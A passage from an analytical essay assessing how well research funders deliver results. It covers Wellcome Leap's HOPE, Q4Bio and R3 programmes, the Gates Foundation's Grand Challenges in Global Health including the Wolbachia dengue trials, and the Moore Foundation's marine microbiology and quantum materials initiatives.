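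Leap probably paid for this study, but this is unconfirmed. The first author and the senior author, Núria Montserrat, worked at the Institute for Bioengineering of Catalonia (IBEC) in Barcelona. hPSCreg's *Engineering functional human kidneys and urinary tracts*, a stem cell research registry entry, lists Leap as the sponsor of a kidney project at IBEC from April 2021 to March 2024 and links it to HOPE's kidney goal. The pig paper came out 19 months after the project ended, an ordinary delay for a biology paper. But the registry does not connect the project with the paper, and the animal experiments it describes were in mice. IBEC's *First transplant in pigs of modified porcine kidneys with human renal organoids* names more than a dozen partner institutions but not Leap. It also describes the result as the product of over a decade of research, so Leap's three years of funding would account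 for only part of it.

IBEC hopes the study will also help it repair donated kidneys before surgeons transplant them, which could make more of them usable and shorten the wait. That would help patients on dialysis, but it would still rely on donors, while Leap wanted an engineered kidney that could replace donor organs. To end dialysis with organoids, researchers would have to connect them to a blood supply, show that they filter blood, and keep them working for years in a person with kidney disease.

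Wellcome Leap makes a bolder claim in *A mouse is not a human, and dialysis is not a kidney*, where it writes that in HOPE "we bioengineered new functional organs, at scale". If "organs" means organoids, the pig study supports "at scale", because IBEC can now make thousands of them. It does not support "functional organs" as a patient or surgeon would understand the term. On the same page, Leap says only that it "aimed to create" better platforms for predicting immune responses, which suggests that it does not claim to have met the drug-testing goal.

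One study is a small sample of a $50 million programme. HOPE also funded Trestle's kidney tissue, and Wellcome Leap illustrated a February 2022 announcement with kidney tissue that laboratories at Harvard and Massachusetts General Hospital had built from organoids. Any of these groups may have come closer to a working kidney. Leap could settle much of the doubt by publishing a list of its HOPE teams' papers and a measurement of how much each piece of kidney tissue filters.

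### The other completed programmes

Of the remaining four programmes, Multi-Channel Psych has the clearest numerical goal, which is to double the number of people with depression who receive an effective treatment on the first try. At the January 2026 showcase, Leap presented a company called Eiro, whose software combines biological measurements to predict which treatment will suit each patient. This product fits the goal, but Leap's description contains no accuracy figure. Even accurate predictions may not help patients much, for example if the available drugs work about equally well for most people.

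SAVE aims to shorten and improve surgical training and to let people who are not doctors carry out some operations. A company called Grendel built a simulator for keyhole surgery that measures trainees' performance, and Leap says it helps them reach competence faster. Another, Keysuite, makes low-cost equipment for keyhole surgery without the gas that surgeons normally use to inflate the abdomen. This could matter a great deal in hospitals that cannot afford the standard equipment. However, medical regulators in each country decide whether people who are not doctors may operate. Leap also groups a home hormone test and a bedside test for signs of deterioration with SAVE, though the hormone test in particular has no obvious connection with training surgeons.

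1kD started from the question of whether "we've been approaching the first 3 years of a child's development all wrong". It is hard to imagine a result that would show the answer is no. Leap may have set its teams narrower targets, but outsiders can't use the published question to judge the teams' work. Leap chose to show a product that a team at Baylor is developing to restore functions of the gut microbiome, the bacteria in the intestine, in the first months of life. Leap says the product "supports healthy infant neurodevelopment". To show that, the team would have to follow treated and untreated babies for long enough to compare how their brains develop. Leap is now running a $50 million programme called FORM on the gut microbiome of mothers and babies, which looks like a successor. This suggests that Leap found the work promising, though it was judging its own programme.

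Delta Tissue had the largest budget of the six completed programmes, and its record is the hardest to assess. It aimed to predict how a person's disease would progress so that doctors could use the prediction when choosing treatment. Such predictions can't be checked until the disease has progressed, which may take longer than the programme lasted. Delta Tissue's absence from the showcase is little evidence of failure, because Leap chose teams with products to present, and research results about tissue may not be products.

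### RNA manufacturing

R3 is still running. It aims to create a distributed network of small factories, called biofoundries, that would make RNA medicines for diseases such as cancer and Zika in normal times and provide extra capacity in a pandemic.

Leap showed two machines from the programme in January 2026. RiboPro's RiboFlux makes mRNA in a continuous flow instead of separate batches. Leap calls it the first integrated system of its kind and says it is designed to go from research to production under the quality rules that drug factories must meet. Centillion's Biofoundry-in-a-Box automates the whole process for research and early drug development. Leap's descriptions include no yields, costs or purity measurements, so neither machine can be compared with existing factories.

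Even if both work as described, R3's goal also requires a network of several sites that can make the same medicine to the same standard, and regulators willing to accept a product made in many places. The sites need enough ordinary work to stay open between pandemics. Better machines could lower their running costs but can't bring in customers. R3 therefore depends more on outside decisions than HOPE or Q4Bio, whose teams could in principle have met their goals in a laboratory.

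### Missed goals and useful knowledge

Q4Bio missed its goal and HOPE's kidney is still a long way off, but these are different kinds of failure. Leap defined a partial success for Q4Bio in advance, so we know that one of six finalists met the lower standard and none met the higher one. Leap also kept the $8 million of prize money that nobody earned. HOPE's published goals don't define a partial success, so outsiders have to decide how much credit two days in a pig's kidney deserves.

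It seems more reasonable to judge a programme by whether its result would change what the next funder does, and whether that funder could find out about it, than by whether it produced new knowledge. Nearly every research programme produces some new knowledge, and a funder that never records a failure cannot tell which of its programme directors chose badly. The pig study does well by this standard, although it is far from ending dialysis, because its method is public, other laboratories can try it, and the outside specialists could say exactly what was missing. Q4Bio does less well so far, because Leap has announced that it learned where quantum computing does not help but has not described the cases.

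Leap's record could also be judged generously, because it deliberately picks goals it may not reach, and a funder whose programmes all succeeded would probably be choosing easy ones. The Trust describes risk-taking and failure as fundamental to how Leap works, and it expects only a small number of breakthroughs by 2030. Leap reports having run 18 programmes, so by the Trust's standard most could fall short without Leap itself having failed, though Leap should then be able to name some that fell short.

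### What a comparison group would add

Even a complete list of results would not show how much of the work would have happened without Leap. It funds strong groups, which tend to find money anyway. Montserrat's laboratory had been working on kidneys for years. Algorithmiq reports collaborations with both IBM and Microsoft in the year before the prize, and IBM was improving its processors for its own reasons throughout Q4Bio. Ashley Montanaro of Phasecraft, one of the finalists, remarked on how fast the hardware and software had improved during the project. Some of what the teams achieved in 2026 would probably have been possible for anyone with access to the new machines.

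The obvious comparison is with teams that applied and didn't get the money. Leap received 164 abstracts for its first programme, and somebody could look up what the rejected teams went on to do. But Leap presumably chose the teams it thought most likely to succeed, so the funded ones should do better even if the money made no difference. Researchers who study grants often get around this by comparing applicants who scored just above and just below the cut-off, but Leap doesn't rank proposals by reviewers' scores, so it has no obvious cut-off. It could instead draw lots between proposals that its director considers equally good, and follow both groups. With only about a dozen teams in a programme, though, this test would detect only very large effects, so Leap would have to pool several programmes and wait for years.

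It is easier to find out whether the products work. Eiro could randomly assign patients to treatment guided by its software or chosen by a doctor as usual, and compare how many recover. This matters especially in depression, where many patients improve with time or on a placebo, and a company that followed only its own users would credit its product with those recoveries. Grendel could randomly assign surgical trainees to its simulator or to standard training, then have examiners who do not know each trainee's group score their operations. Baylor could do the same with infants, over a longer period. These are all ordinary trials, and the simulator trial would cost far less than a Leap programme, though the infant trial might cost a good deal more than one.

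A trial of that sort would show whether Leap had paid for something that helps people, but not whether the ARPA model had produced it faster than ordinary grants would have. No single programme can show that; a funder would have to support similar work both ways at the same time and compare the results.

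## The Gates Foundation's Grand Challenges in Global Health

In January 2003, seventeen years before Wellcome Leap started, Bill Gates announced a $200 million programme called Grand Challenges in Global Health at the World Economic Forum in Davos. At the time, only 10% of medical research dealt with the diseases behind 90% of the world's ill health, according to the Gates Foundation's *$200 Million Grant to Accelerate Research on "Grand Challenges" in Global Health* (2003). The programme started without projects or scientists. It followed the example of the mathematician David Hilbert, whose 1900 list of unsolved problems kept other mathematicians busy for a century. The first grants date from 2005, so there has been far more time to see their results than those of Leap's grants.

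### From 14 problems to 45 projects

A board of 20 scientists and health experts from 13 countries wrote the list of challenges. Its chair was Harold Varmus, a Nobel-winning biologist and former director of the National Institutes of Health. Varmus, Klausner and colleagues (2003) describe the process in *Grand Challenges in Global Health*. The board asked scientists around the world for ideas and received 1,048 in under three months. It then met for two days in August 2003 and agreed on 14 challenges by oral consensus.

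The board required each grand challenge to name one scientific or technical obstacle whose removal would help with several diseases, a narrower aim than "cure malaria". One challenge, for example, was to "prepare vaccines that do not require refrigeration". The board set the goals and left the methods to the applicants, much as DARPA does. It excluded exploratory research, as well as training scientists or building laboratories in poor countries.

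Staff and board members screened about 1,600 proposals and invited just over 400 full applications. Seven panels with more than 150 experts then judged how likely each team was to solve its challenge, according to the Gates Foundation. The board's executive committee and foundation staff used the panels' comments to make the final choice. In May 2005 the foundation added $250 million to support more projects, bringing its commitment to $450 million.

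The Gates Foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Initiative Selects 43 Groundbreaking Research Projects* (2005) announced 43 grants worth $436.6 million in June. The total soon rose to 45 grants worth $458 million, an average of about $10 million each, according to the foundation's *Grand Challenges in Global Health Grants Awarded* (2005). Later accounts, including D'Argenio and Tesfagiorgis (2016) in *Decade of Innovation*, often give 44 without explaining the difference, but 45 is the best figure for the first round. The Wellcome Trust, which later set up Leap, contributed $27.1 million, and Canada's health research agency added $4.5 million.

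The board had hoped to make awards around October 2004, but the awards came eight months later, twenty months after the call for proposals. Leap says it needs under 100 days. Much of the difference comes from the panels and committees that Dugan and Gabriel later argued against.

### Steven Buchsbaum and the missing exit

Steven Buchsbaum, a physicist and DARPA veteran who had helped to launch HSARPA, joined the foundation in 2005 and later led its work on expanding Grand Challenges, according to his World Health Summit biography, *Steven Buchsbaum*.

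Buchsbaum can have had little influence on the list of challenges, which was nearly two years old when he arrived, or on the first awards, which came out the same year. *Reflecting Back on a Grand Decade of Innovation* (Buchsbaum, 2018) mentions his time at both agencies but does not say that he ran the projects as DARPA would. Staff from four organisations managed the programme jointly, and there is no sign that any one person could start and stop projects on their own authority.

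Buchsbaum said that committing large sums had limited the foundation's ability to change course or take up new approaches, according to Devex's *Gates Foundation changes strategy for global health research*. The foundation had billions of dollars, but much of what it had set aside for this kind of research was tied up in grants that ran for up to five years.

### The verdict after ten years

In 2010, as the first grants ended, the foundation brought the scientists to Seattle to decide whose work to continue. Gates told the New York Times (in an article reprinted by the Deccan Herald) that he had thought some projects would be saving lives by then. He expected that to take about ten more years. He estimated that up to two-thirds of the grants had ended or might soon end without renewal. Not all of these projects had failed. Rafi Ahmed, an immunologist at Emory University, lost his grant because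 drug companies and the National Institutes of Health were offering him money.

The better-known assessment came at the tenth-anniversary meeting in October 2014, where Gates used the word "naive" four times about himself and the foundation. By then the foundation had spent about $1 billion on Grand Challenges, including the smaller grants that followed the first round. No project had yet made a significant contribution to saving lives in poor countries, according to HeraldNet's *After 10 years, few payoffs from Bill Gates' 'Grand Challenges'*. The foundation thought 20% of the original projects, or about nine, were on track to have a real-world effect. Gates said he had expected roughly that rate. If so, he was about right on the number of successes but had badly underestimated how long they would take.

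Some of the science proved harder than planned. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at Caltech, wanted to remove stem cells from patients' bone marrow and reprogramme them to make antibodies against HIV. But the virus he needed to carry the new genes could cause cancer, and collecting bone marrow in rural Africa wasn't practical. Other scientists then found better antibodies, and the foundation changed the grant's goal.

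Gates also said he had underestimated the steps after the laboratory: clinical trials, cheap manufacturing and acceptance in poor countries. Trials there had become slower and more expensive as ethical standards rose. Even a project that was meeting its interim goals could stall. A team breeding more nutritious cassava, a root that is a staple for 800 million people, ran into campaigns by Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth against its field trials in Nigeria and Uganda.

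The foundation had thought least about delivery. In 2013 the Indian city of Raichur received several high-tech toilets that the foundation had paid for, at about $8,000 each, but residents refused to use them. Mundel (2014), in *Celebrating Ten Years of Grand Challenges*, wrote that focusing on the technology was not enough, because people also had to want to use the product. *A Visual Dashboard for Moving Health Technologies From "Lab to Village"*, a 2007 paper about the programme, had already warned that the projects needed to pay serious attention to how their products would reach people.

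### Vaccines that did not need a fridge

Three of the 14 challenges were to create childhood vaccines that work in a single dose, need no refrigeration or need no needle. Most vaccines have to stay cold all the way to the clinic, and 27 million children a year were missing basic immunisation, so these were reasonable goals. Gates expected "a bunch of thermostable vaccines by 2010", meaning heat-resistant ones. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see even one by 2015.

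Several of the inventions worked, at least in the laboratory. Abraham Sonenshein of Tufts University put tetanus vaccine proteins into a bacterial spore that survives heat and can be sprayed into the nose. His grant ended before he could add diphtheria and whooping cough or start human trials. Robert Sievers, a chemist at the University of Colorado, attached a measles vaccine to a sugar that could be stored dry and inhaled. His first sugar failed, and so did an inhaler based on a goose call, but he found replacements for both. The foundation did not renew his grant either, but he arranged for the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, to test the vaccine.

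Clinics were already giving about a dozen vaccines that needed refrigeration. If one or two of them no longer need it, the clinic saves very little, because it still needs a fridge, electricity and cold transport for the rest. The big savings come only when none of the vaccines needs refrigeration. Meanwhile, funders had put billions of dollars into refrigerated distribution. Hundreds of millions of that came from the Gates Foundation, which was funding improvements to the cold supply chain while also paying scientists to make it unnecessary.

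Buchsbaum told Sharma (2015), a reporter for the science news site SciDev.Net, that most of these projects were not on a path to changing how vaccines reach people. Part of the reason was that the foundation had never asked precisely enough "how thermostable does a vaccine have to be to change the market conditions". The challenge did not specify a temperature, a number of days or a list of vaccines.

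The goal was testable, since anyone could check whether a vaccine survived without a fridge. But heat stability was a proxy for reaching more children, and it could improve without any more children getting vaccinated. A goal that covered every routine vaccine would have matched the outcome better, though it would have cost far more than the $20 million limit on each grant. A narrower goal might also have worked, because a measles vaccine that lasted a few days without a fridge could help in a mass campaign against measles alone, even if nothing else changed.

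The foundation had required each team to write a "global access plan" showing how its product would be affordable and practical in poor countries. These plans did not solve the problem, probably because an inventor can plan to make a vaccine cheap but has no say over whether a health ministry reorganises its supply chain to use it. Grand Challenges later had more success working with existing vaccine refrigerators. Buchsbaum's examples include Nexleaf Analytics, which monitors the refrigerators remotely, and Logistimo, which tracks supplies. He calls both companies thriving, though he was speaking for their funder.

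### The mosquitoes that stopped spreading dengue

The programme's best result so far came from a project that Gates named as a favourite in 2014. Scott O'Neill, a biologist at the University of Queensland, received $7 million in 2005 to work on dengue, a viral disease that the mosquito *Aedes aegypti* carries. Only older mosquitoes can transmit the virus, so O'Neill planned to make mosquitoes die younger by infecting them with *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in other insects.

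His team then discovered that mosquitoes carrying *Wolbachia* didn't spread dengue anyway, as The Hindu's *Special mosquitoes being bred to fight dengue* recounts. The team could therefore let them live and replace the wild population. Infected females pass the bacterium to their young, and when an infected male mates with an uninfected female, her eggs do not hatch. Once enough mosquitoes are infected, the bacterium spreads by itself.

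The challenge called for ways to "deplete or incapacitate" disease-carrying insects, so the new method still fitted the goal. If the grant had depended on a go/no-go milestone for mosquito lifespan, a strict manager might have stopped the project just as it became useful.

Utarini, Indriani and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Wolbachia-infected mosquito deployments for the control of dengue*, tested the method in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. They divided an area with about 312,000 residents into 24 zones of roughly one square kilometre each. In 2017 they placed eggs of infected mosquitoes in 12 randomly chosen zones, in 9 to 14 rounds. The other 12 received only the usual mosquito control.

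From January 2018 the researchers enrolled people aged 3 to 45 who came to any of 18 clinics with a fever that had lasted one to four days, and tested their blood for dengue. They then compared where the patients with dengue lived with where the others lived, an approach called a test-negative design. The mosquitoes should have no effect on fevers with other causes, so the researchers could use the patients without dengue to estimate how many people from each zone visit a clinic when they are ill.

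Among the 6,306 people in the analysis, 67 of the 2,905 from the treated zones had dengue (2.3%), compared with 318 of the 3,401 from the untreated zones (9.4%). The estimated reduction was 77%, with a 95% confidence interval of 65% to 85%. Thirteen people from the treated zones went to hospital with dengue, compared with 102 from the untreated zones. Covid-19 ended recruitment at 385 dengue cases instead of the planned 400, which hardly matters with an effect this large. The trial had no placebo mosquitoes, but the releases had finished before recruitment began, and most residents probably didn't know which kind of zone they lived in.

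The Yogyakarta trial counted only people who felt ill enough to visit a clinic. A second randomised trial, in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, tested the blood of more than 5,700 schoolchildren over four years to detect infections directly. Infections with dengue and chikungunya, which the same mosquito spreads, were about 69% lower in the neighbourhoods with *Wolbachia*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists report strong new evidence that specially bred mosquitoes can fend off dengue* (2026). For dengue, 4% of tests were positive in the release zones and 14% elsewhere, according to bdnews24's *Brazil's 'bacteria-carrying mosquitoes' deliver dengue breakthrough* (2026). The researchers presented these results at a conference in November 2026. Until a full paper appears, the results deserve less weight than Yogyakarta's, but they make it much less likely that the first trial's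 result was due to chance.

The method has worked better in some cities than in others. In Niterói, a Brazilian city of half a million people, reported dengue fell by 89% compared with the ten years before the releases, according to *Long-Term Durability and Public Health Impact of City-Wide wMel Wolbachia Mosquito Releases*. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may explain some of the drop, but the city also had far less dengue than the surrounding state during the 2024 epidemic. Across the bay in Rio de Janeiro, the same organisation released 67 million mosquitoes, but on average only 32% of local mosquitoes ended up carrying the bacterium. Reported dengue there fell by 38%, according to *The long-term persistence of the wMel strain in Rio de Janeiro*. In Yogyakarta, typically about 96% of mosquitoes carried the bacterium, and only zones above 80% showed protection.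 Nobody knows for certain why the two Brazilian cities differ.

### How far this changes the verdict

According to the New York Times, O'Neill's project was the fastest-moving in 2010. It still took six years to reach its first field test and sixteen to publish a randomised result, although the original grants were for five years. In 2010 Gates revised his estimate and guessed that the first projects would need about another decade, which turned out to be a good guess. Gates's 2014 verdict was therefore correct when he gave it, but it was too early to show whether the programme had failed.

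The other projects with a public record have had mixed results:

| Project | Original aim | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| *Wolbachia* | Shorten mosquitoes' lives | Two randomised trials found large reductions in dengue |
| Tuberculosis | Develop drugs for latent infection | A flagship project found no new drugs; its tools and partnerships continue |
| Gene drive | Make mosquitoes have mostly male young | Worked in caged mosquitoes; no field release by 2023 |
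| Cassava | Put more nutrients in a staple crop | Meeting interim goals in 2010, about ten years from finishing |
| Hand-held laboratory | Test one drop of blood for many infections | $15 million grant, not renewed in 2010 |
| HIV antibodies | Reprogramme blood stem cells | Foundation switched to muscle cells by 2010 |

The public record for several of these ends in 2010, and the teams may have made progress since. In his speech *Grand Challenges Annual Meeting 2023*, Gates (2023) credited the consortium behind an early tuberculosis grant with laying the groundwork for the TB Drug Accelerator, a 25-member partnership that he says is largely responsible for today's supply of new drug candidates. He may be right, but none of those drugs had replaced the standard treatment when he spoke.

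*Wolbachia* can bring the programme only limited credit, for two reasons. Dengue infects around 400 million people a year and kills about 40,000, so the method mostly prevents illness and crowded hospitals. Even a very good dengue programme would score modestly on lives saved, the measure Gates used in 2014. The foundation also shared the cost with the Australian government, which helped pay for the field trials, and an Indonesian charity, the Tahija Foundation, which supported the Yogyakarta trial. O'Neill's original $7 million grant was about 1.5% of the first round's money. Still, it is a good sign when other funders take over a project, and without that grant there might have been nothing to take over.

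### Smaller grants

The foundation changed its approach in March 2008, when it announced Grand Challenges Explorations, a $100 million program for early ideas (Hotez, 2008, *Training the Next Generation of Global Health Scientists*). Each grant was worth $100,000, with more money later for promising ideas. The foundation could now fund about a hundred ideas for the price of one average grant from 2005. By early 2014 it had made more than 800 of these grants in over 50 countries (Buchsbaum, 2014, *Grand Challenge Grants and the Gates Model*).

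Peter Singer, who helped design the original programme, came to the same conclusion in *Grand Challenges* (2014). He wrote that it had been a mistake to offer up to $20 million for everything, and that it was better to start at $100,000 and set clear conditions for growth. Dugan and Gabriel make a similar case for contracts that a funder can end early.

Small grants also have drawbacks. By 2014 none of the Explorations projects had succeeded either. Gates conceded that $100,000 would not buy a breakthrough, and said it let scientists "moonlight" by adding a new goal to work they already had funding for. A grant of that size suits an idea that a team can test in a few months with equipment it owns, but it would not have suited O'Neill, whose team spent years learning to move *Wolbachia* from fruit flies into mosquito embryos with microscopic glass needles. A funder that made only small first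 grants might have ended his project before it worked. The obvious answer is to offer both sizes, and the foundation did keep supporting a few of the large projects.

Later rounds also moved away from pure technology. The foundation required lead investigators from low- and middle-income countries for two new challenges in 2014, on gender inequality and on the health of mothers and children. Canada, Brazil, India and the US Agency for International Development (USAID) started their own versions. USAID chose products that were closer to use, and it estimated that one of them, a cheap antiseptic gel for newborns' umbilical cords, had saved 5,000 lives in Nepal by 2014.

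### Who checked the results

At the anniversary meeting, Varmus, who had chaired the board, asked, "Was the program actually a success?" and answered, "We don't know." He wanted the foundation, which is known for its emphasis on measurement, to carry out a critical evaluation. David McCoy, a public health researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told Sharma that there had been very little independent evaluation. He also objected that the foundation tended to claim credit for solutions that many funders had paid for, and that the search for new technology diverted attention from weak health systems.

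Foundation staff responded to some of this criticism. Buchsbaum admitted that the shift from technology towards delivery had not happened across the whole foundation. *How Do We Measure the Value of Grand Challenges?* (Buchsbaum, 2014) described each call for proposals as an experiment to learn from. The foundation had also ranked its own projects by success, but later acknowledged that the ranking did not count knowledge that had not yet led to a product, or the research capacity that the grants built in poorer countries. In 2016 it published a retrospective with detailed case studies of 14 of the original projects.

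This evidence isn't independent, because the foundation chose the 14 cases and published them itself. Readers can't tell whether the other 31 or so projects did better or worse. The foundation's standard of success has also changed. In 2003 the board deliberately excluded field-building and research capacity from the programme. In 2018 Buchsbaum wrote that the growth of the partner network and of direct funding to innovators might prove more valuable than the innovations themselves. Gates now says that building a scientific community was one of two goals from the start. Both benefits may be real, and in 2010 Gates gave the programme an A for drawing attention to the field. But the programme set out to remove 14 specific obstacles, and the foundation should first report how many it removed.

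An outside evaluator could still learn a good deal from the roughly 360 teams that wrote full proposals in 2004 and did not get a grant. Expert panels assessed every proposal, and if their scores survive, the evaluator could compare teams just above and just below the funding cut-off, which Leap's way of choosing projects rules out. Few teams would be close to the cut-off, though there would be more in Explorations. The foundation could also build the comparison into new work, including the stillbirth programme it now funds with Leap.

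## The Moore Foundation's time-limited science initiatives

The Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation decides whether to keep funding whole fields, much as the Gates Foundation did in 2010 for individual Grand Challenges projects. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, and his wife Betty set it up in 2000 to support science, environmental conservation and patient care. It funds each field through what it calls an initiative, which has a budget, a list of intended outcomes and an expectation that the foundation will eventually leave the field.

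### The life of an initiative

Staff begin with a few separate grants and a formal investigation of the field. According to the Moore Foundation's *20th Anniversary Annual Report*, they ask four questions about every candidate:

- Is the problem important?
- Can the foundation make a lasting difference that would not happen without it?
- Can anyone measure progress?
- Does the work strengthen the rest of the portfolio?

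Ed Penhoet, an early president of the foundation, wanted every programme to have measurable outcomes within a decade. He thought less time would not be enough and a longer horizon would be too abstract. Staff write a theory of change, a plan that explains how the grants should lead to the outcomes. They then make several kinds of grant, look for intermediate results and adjust the mix as they learn. At set points the foundation pays outsiders to evaluate the initiative, and uses their findings to help decide whether to renew it or leave.

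The Moore Foundation's time-limited programmes can last more than a decade. Its closed programmes include one on wild salmon that ran from 2001 to 2017, one on nursing that lasted 12 years and one on marine microbes that lasted 17. Under a time limit, the foundation regularly reviews whether to continue a programme and often changes the original end date.

Some of the foundation's goals are easy to test, though those in basic science are harder. In patient care, it put $85 million over six years into reducing serious preventable harm and death from diagnostic errors by 15%, a target much like those Wellcome Leap sets. It has since closed that programme and says a centre at the University of California, San Francisco carries on the work, but its list of closed programmes doesn't mention whether harm fell by 15%.

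### The Marine Microbiology Initiative

Ocean microbes produce half of the planet's oxygen and take up vast amounts of carbon dioxide, but in the early 2000s scientists knew little about which ones lived there or what they did. DNA sequencing had just become good enough to identify microbes that nobody could grow in a laboratory, but few funders were supporting its use on the ocean. In November 2003 the Moore and Sloan foundations paid for a workshop of about 50 scientists in Monterey Bay, California. The University of Hawaii credits the workshop with starting at least three funding programmes, at Moore, Sloan and the Agouron Institute. Moore's programme, the Marine Microbiology Initiative (MMI), began in 2004.

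MMI's first aim was to find out which microbes live in the ocean. In September 2004 the foundation gave the J. Craig Venter Institute $8.6 million to sequence the genomes of at least 155 marine microbes within two years, according to the foundation's grants database entry, *Moore Microbial Genome Sequencing Project*. Outsiders could check whether the institute met this target by counting the finished sequences, which it was to put in public databases. The foundation also gave four leading scientists almost $5.5 million each over five years, MIT News reported. Two of them, Penny Chisholm and Ed DeLong, worked at MIT.

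In May 2011 the foundation approved a second phase, to run until 2019, and added $105 million, according to Science-Metrix's *Evaluation of the Marine Microbiology Initiative* (2018). The focus moved to how microbes affect one another and pass nutrients through the sea. MMI set ten outcomes for 2015 and another set for 2019, and these dates gave the work more structure than most basic research has. But the overall goal was that "a new paradigm will be established", and only other marine microbiologists could judge whether one had been.

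In 2012 the foundation spread its money more widely, choosing 16 investigators at 14 institutions to share up to $35 million over five years, according to the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation Identifies 16 Leading Scientists*. They would receive an average of up to about $2.2 million each, less than half of what each of the first four had received. Other grants paid for interdisciplinary teams, new instruments, and data and methods that the whole field could use.

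Staff came closest to directing the research in 2015, when the foundation awarded more than 100 scientists at 33 institutions $8 million for genetic tools (Moore Foundation, 2015). Biologists often find out what a gene does by altering it and seeing what changes, but they had no good way to do this in most marine microbes. Jon Kaye, who ran MMI, said that finding bottlenecks in science was an important part of the foundation's work, and that removing them often means taking a risk.

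The Moore Foundation gave the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution $324,407 in September 2015 to find out which single-celled marine organisms would be suitable for genetic tools. In October 2018 it gave Woods Hole $444,877 to develop new tools for some of these organisms. The foundation appears to have paid for the next step after a cheaper test had gone well, though its list of grants doesn't connect the two grants.

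### An exclusive circle

The foundation hired Science-Metrix, a research evaluation firm, to assess the second phase. The firm drew on the foundation's records, publication data, a survey of scientists with second-phase grants, interviews inside the foundation, visits and discussions with grantees, and an expert panel. It also studied how much risk the foundation had taken, and what kind. Five outside advisers helped design the assessment and commented on the results.

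Half of these sources were people who had received the money or given it away. Rejected applicants are not on the list, so the method probably made MMI look better than a wider survey would have. The evaluators gave MMI very high marks and found that it had achieved its goals, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How a Major Research Funder Decided to Wrap Up its Longest-Running Science Initiative*. They praised its flexibility, the way it brought researchers together and its willingness to make long and risky commitments.

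The evaluation's method favoured MMI, so its main criticism carries more weight. The evaluators reported a "well-founded perception of exclusivity in the allocation of grants". People complained that the foundation explained too little about how it chose grantees, that the awards were large and that the same scientists often received more than one. Some interviewees worried that MMI had divided the field into haves and have-nots. An earlier review of MMI had made a similar criticism.

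The Moore Foundation chose the 2012 investigators through an open competition with applicants from around the world, according to the University of Hawaii Foundation. But an open competition can favour a small group if the judges weigh past achievements heavily, since a large grant helps its holder achieve more. DeLong, one of the first four investigators, won again in 2012.

Kaye told Inside Philanthropy that the foundation's job differs from that of a funder who supports a whole research community. The foundation believes a few large grants move a field faster than many small ones. That may be true, but MMI could not show it, because the foundation never funded the field broadly for comparison. Repeat grants to the same scientists also limit what a funder can learn, since it never finds out what other scientists would have done with the money.

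### The decision to leave

In December 2018 the foundation told grantees that it would close MMI in 2021. Staff had always expected to end the initiative at some point, and Kaye gave three reasons for the timing. The evaluators thought MMI had met its goals, and other funders had entered the field, including the Simons Foundation, the Schmidt Ocean Institute and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Moore also had in mind a new $140 million initiative on aquatic symbiosis, the study of how microbes live with one another and with larger organisms in the sea and in fresh water.

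The expert panel that rated MMI highly also recommended that the foundation keep building on its advances. The foundation was right not to treat this recommendation as decisive, because specialists rarely advise a funder to leave their field.

Kaye said Moore was the only funder in the area in 2004 and for many years afterwards, but Sloan and the Agouron Institute had started programmes after the same workshop. He may have meant that nobody else was spending on Moore's scale. The newer funders he named mattered mainly if they would support the people Moore was about to stop funding.

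### Quantum materials

The foundation's other large science initiative, Emergent Phenomena in Quantum Systems (EPiQS), has run for 13 years and is still open. It funds physicists who study quantum materials, solids whose electrons act together in ways that nobody could predict from the behavior of a single electron. The best-known examples are superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance, but only at very low temperatures.

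RTI International's *External Evaluation of the Emergent Phenomena in Quantum Systems Initiative* (2018) describes the problem the foundation wanted to solve. American physicists had relied on big industrial laboratories, mainly at IBM and AT&T, for high-quality samples, but those companies withdrew from the field in the 1990s. University physics departments were reluctant to hire people who made samples, because the work is expensive and can look more like engineering than science. Federal grants were also not keeping up with costs.

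EPiQS made its first award in 2013, with a budget of $90 million through 2019. Its main awards in that phase were:

| Award | Number | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experimental Investigators | 19 | $1.8M over five years | Ambitious experiments by established physicists |
| Synthesis Investigators | 12 | $1.5M–$1.9M over five years | Making and sharing high-quality samples |
| Moore Fellows in Materials Synthesis | 4 | $1.2M–$1.5M | Helping young faculty who make samples to get started |
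| Theory Centers | 6 | Two to four new postdocs a year at each | Theory to guide the experiments |
| Rapid Response | 5 | $650,000–$1.5M | Risky ideas from outside the main competitions |

It also paid for large equipment, visits between laboratories and an annual meeting of the investigators.

The foundation chose people more than projects, and reviewers gave heavy weight to what each applicant had discovered in the previous eight to ten years. Proposals had to be short, with no figures or references, and the foundation set the award size in advance. Every Experimental and Synthesis Investigator in RTI's survey said the proposal differed in substance from one they would send to a federal agency.

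Grantees could change direction mid-grant when they found something more interesting. They needed at most a quick call to the foundation to make a purchase, hire someone or travel to a conference. One investigator hired a postdoc trained in chemistry instead of physics, which a federal grant might not have allowed, and the hire helped the group develop a new way to analyse materials. RTI reports that grantees saw the programme staff as peers rather than supervisors. The grantees' annual reports included a section for failures.

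The foundation allows universities to add only 12.5% to a grant for overheads, while major universities generally charge at least 50%. Wellcome Leap pays the full rate. About 89 cents of each dollar goes to the research at Moore's rate, compared with about 67 cents at 50%. Universities argue that they in effect subsidise Moore's grants, covering some of the extra 22 cents from their own budgets.

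### What the EPiQS evaluators found

RTI interviewed more than 100 people, including applicants who had not won a grant and managers at federal agencies, so it seems to have heard from more outsiders than Science-Metrix did. It also surveyed 59 grantees, of whom 46 gave usable answers. A separate panel of six physicists judged the science.

Journal articles that acknowledged EPiQS rose from 3 in 2014 to 247 in 2017. Most grantees would have published something anyway, so the increase mainly shows that they were working. Several other findings are better evidence of what the money changed. RTI found that grantees took on research that ordinary federal grants would not have supported, and that they formed collaborations they thought unlikely without EPiQS. Almost all of the former postdocs had found permanent research jobs, about half of them in the United States. University physics department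 leaders said the awards had helped them hire people who make samples, though RTI warned that many other factors affect hiring.

RTI's sharpest criticism was about measurement. EPiQS aimed to "catalyze transformative change" in the field, but neither the staff nor the grantees had a clear definition of transformative change. The foundation planned to count new methods, techniques, models and instruments, but specialists often disagree about whether a method is really new. It also planned to count publications and citations, while its staff were telling grantees not to worry about them. The staff were right, because a scientist can raise both counts without discovering anything important. Some grantees remained unsure what the foundation expected, and one told RTI, "I imagine that I have to show something for the $1.8 million."

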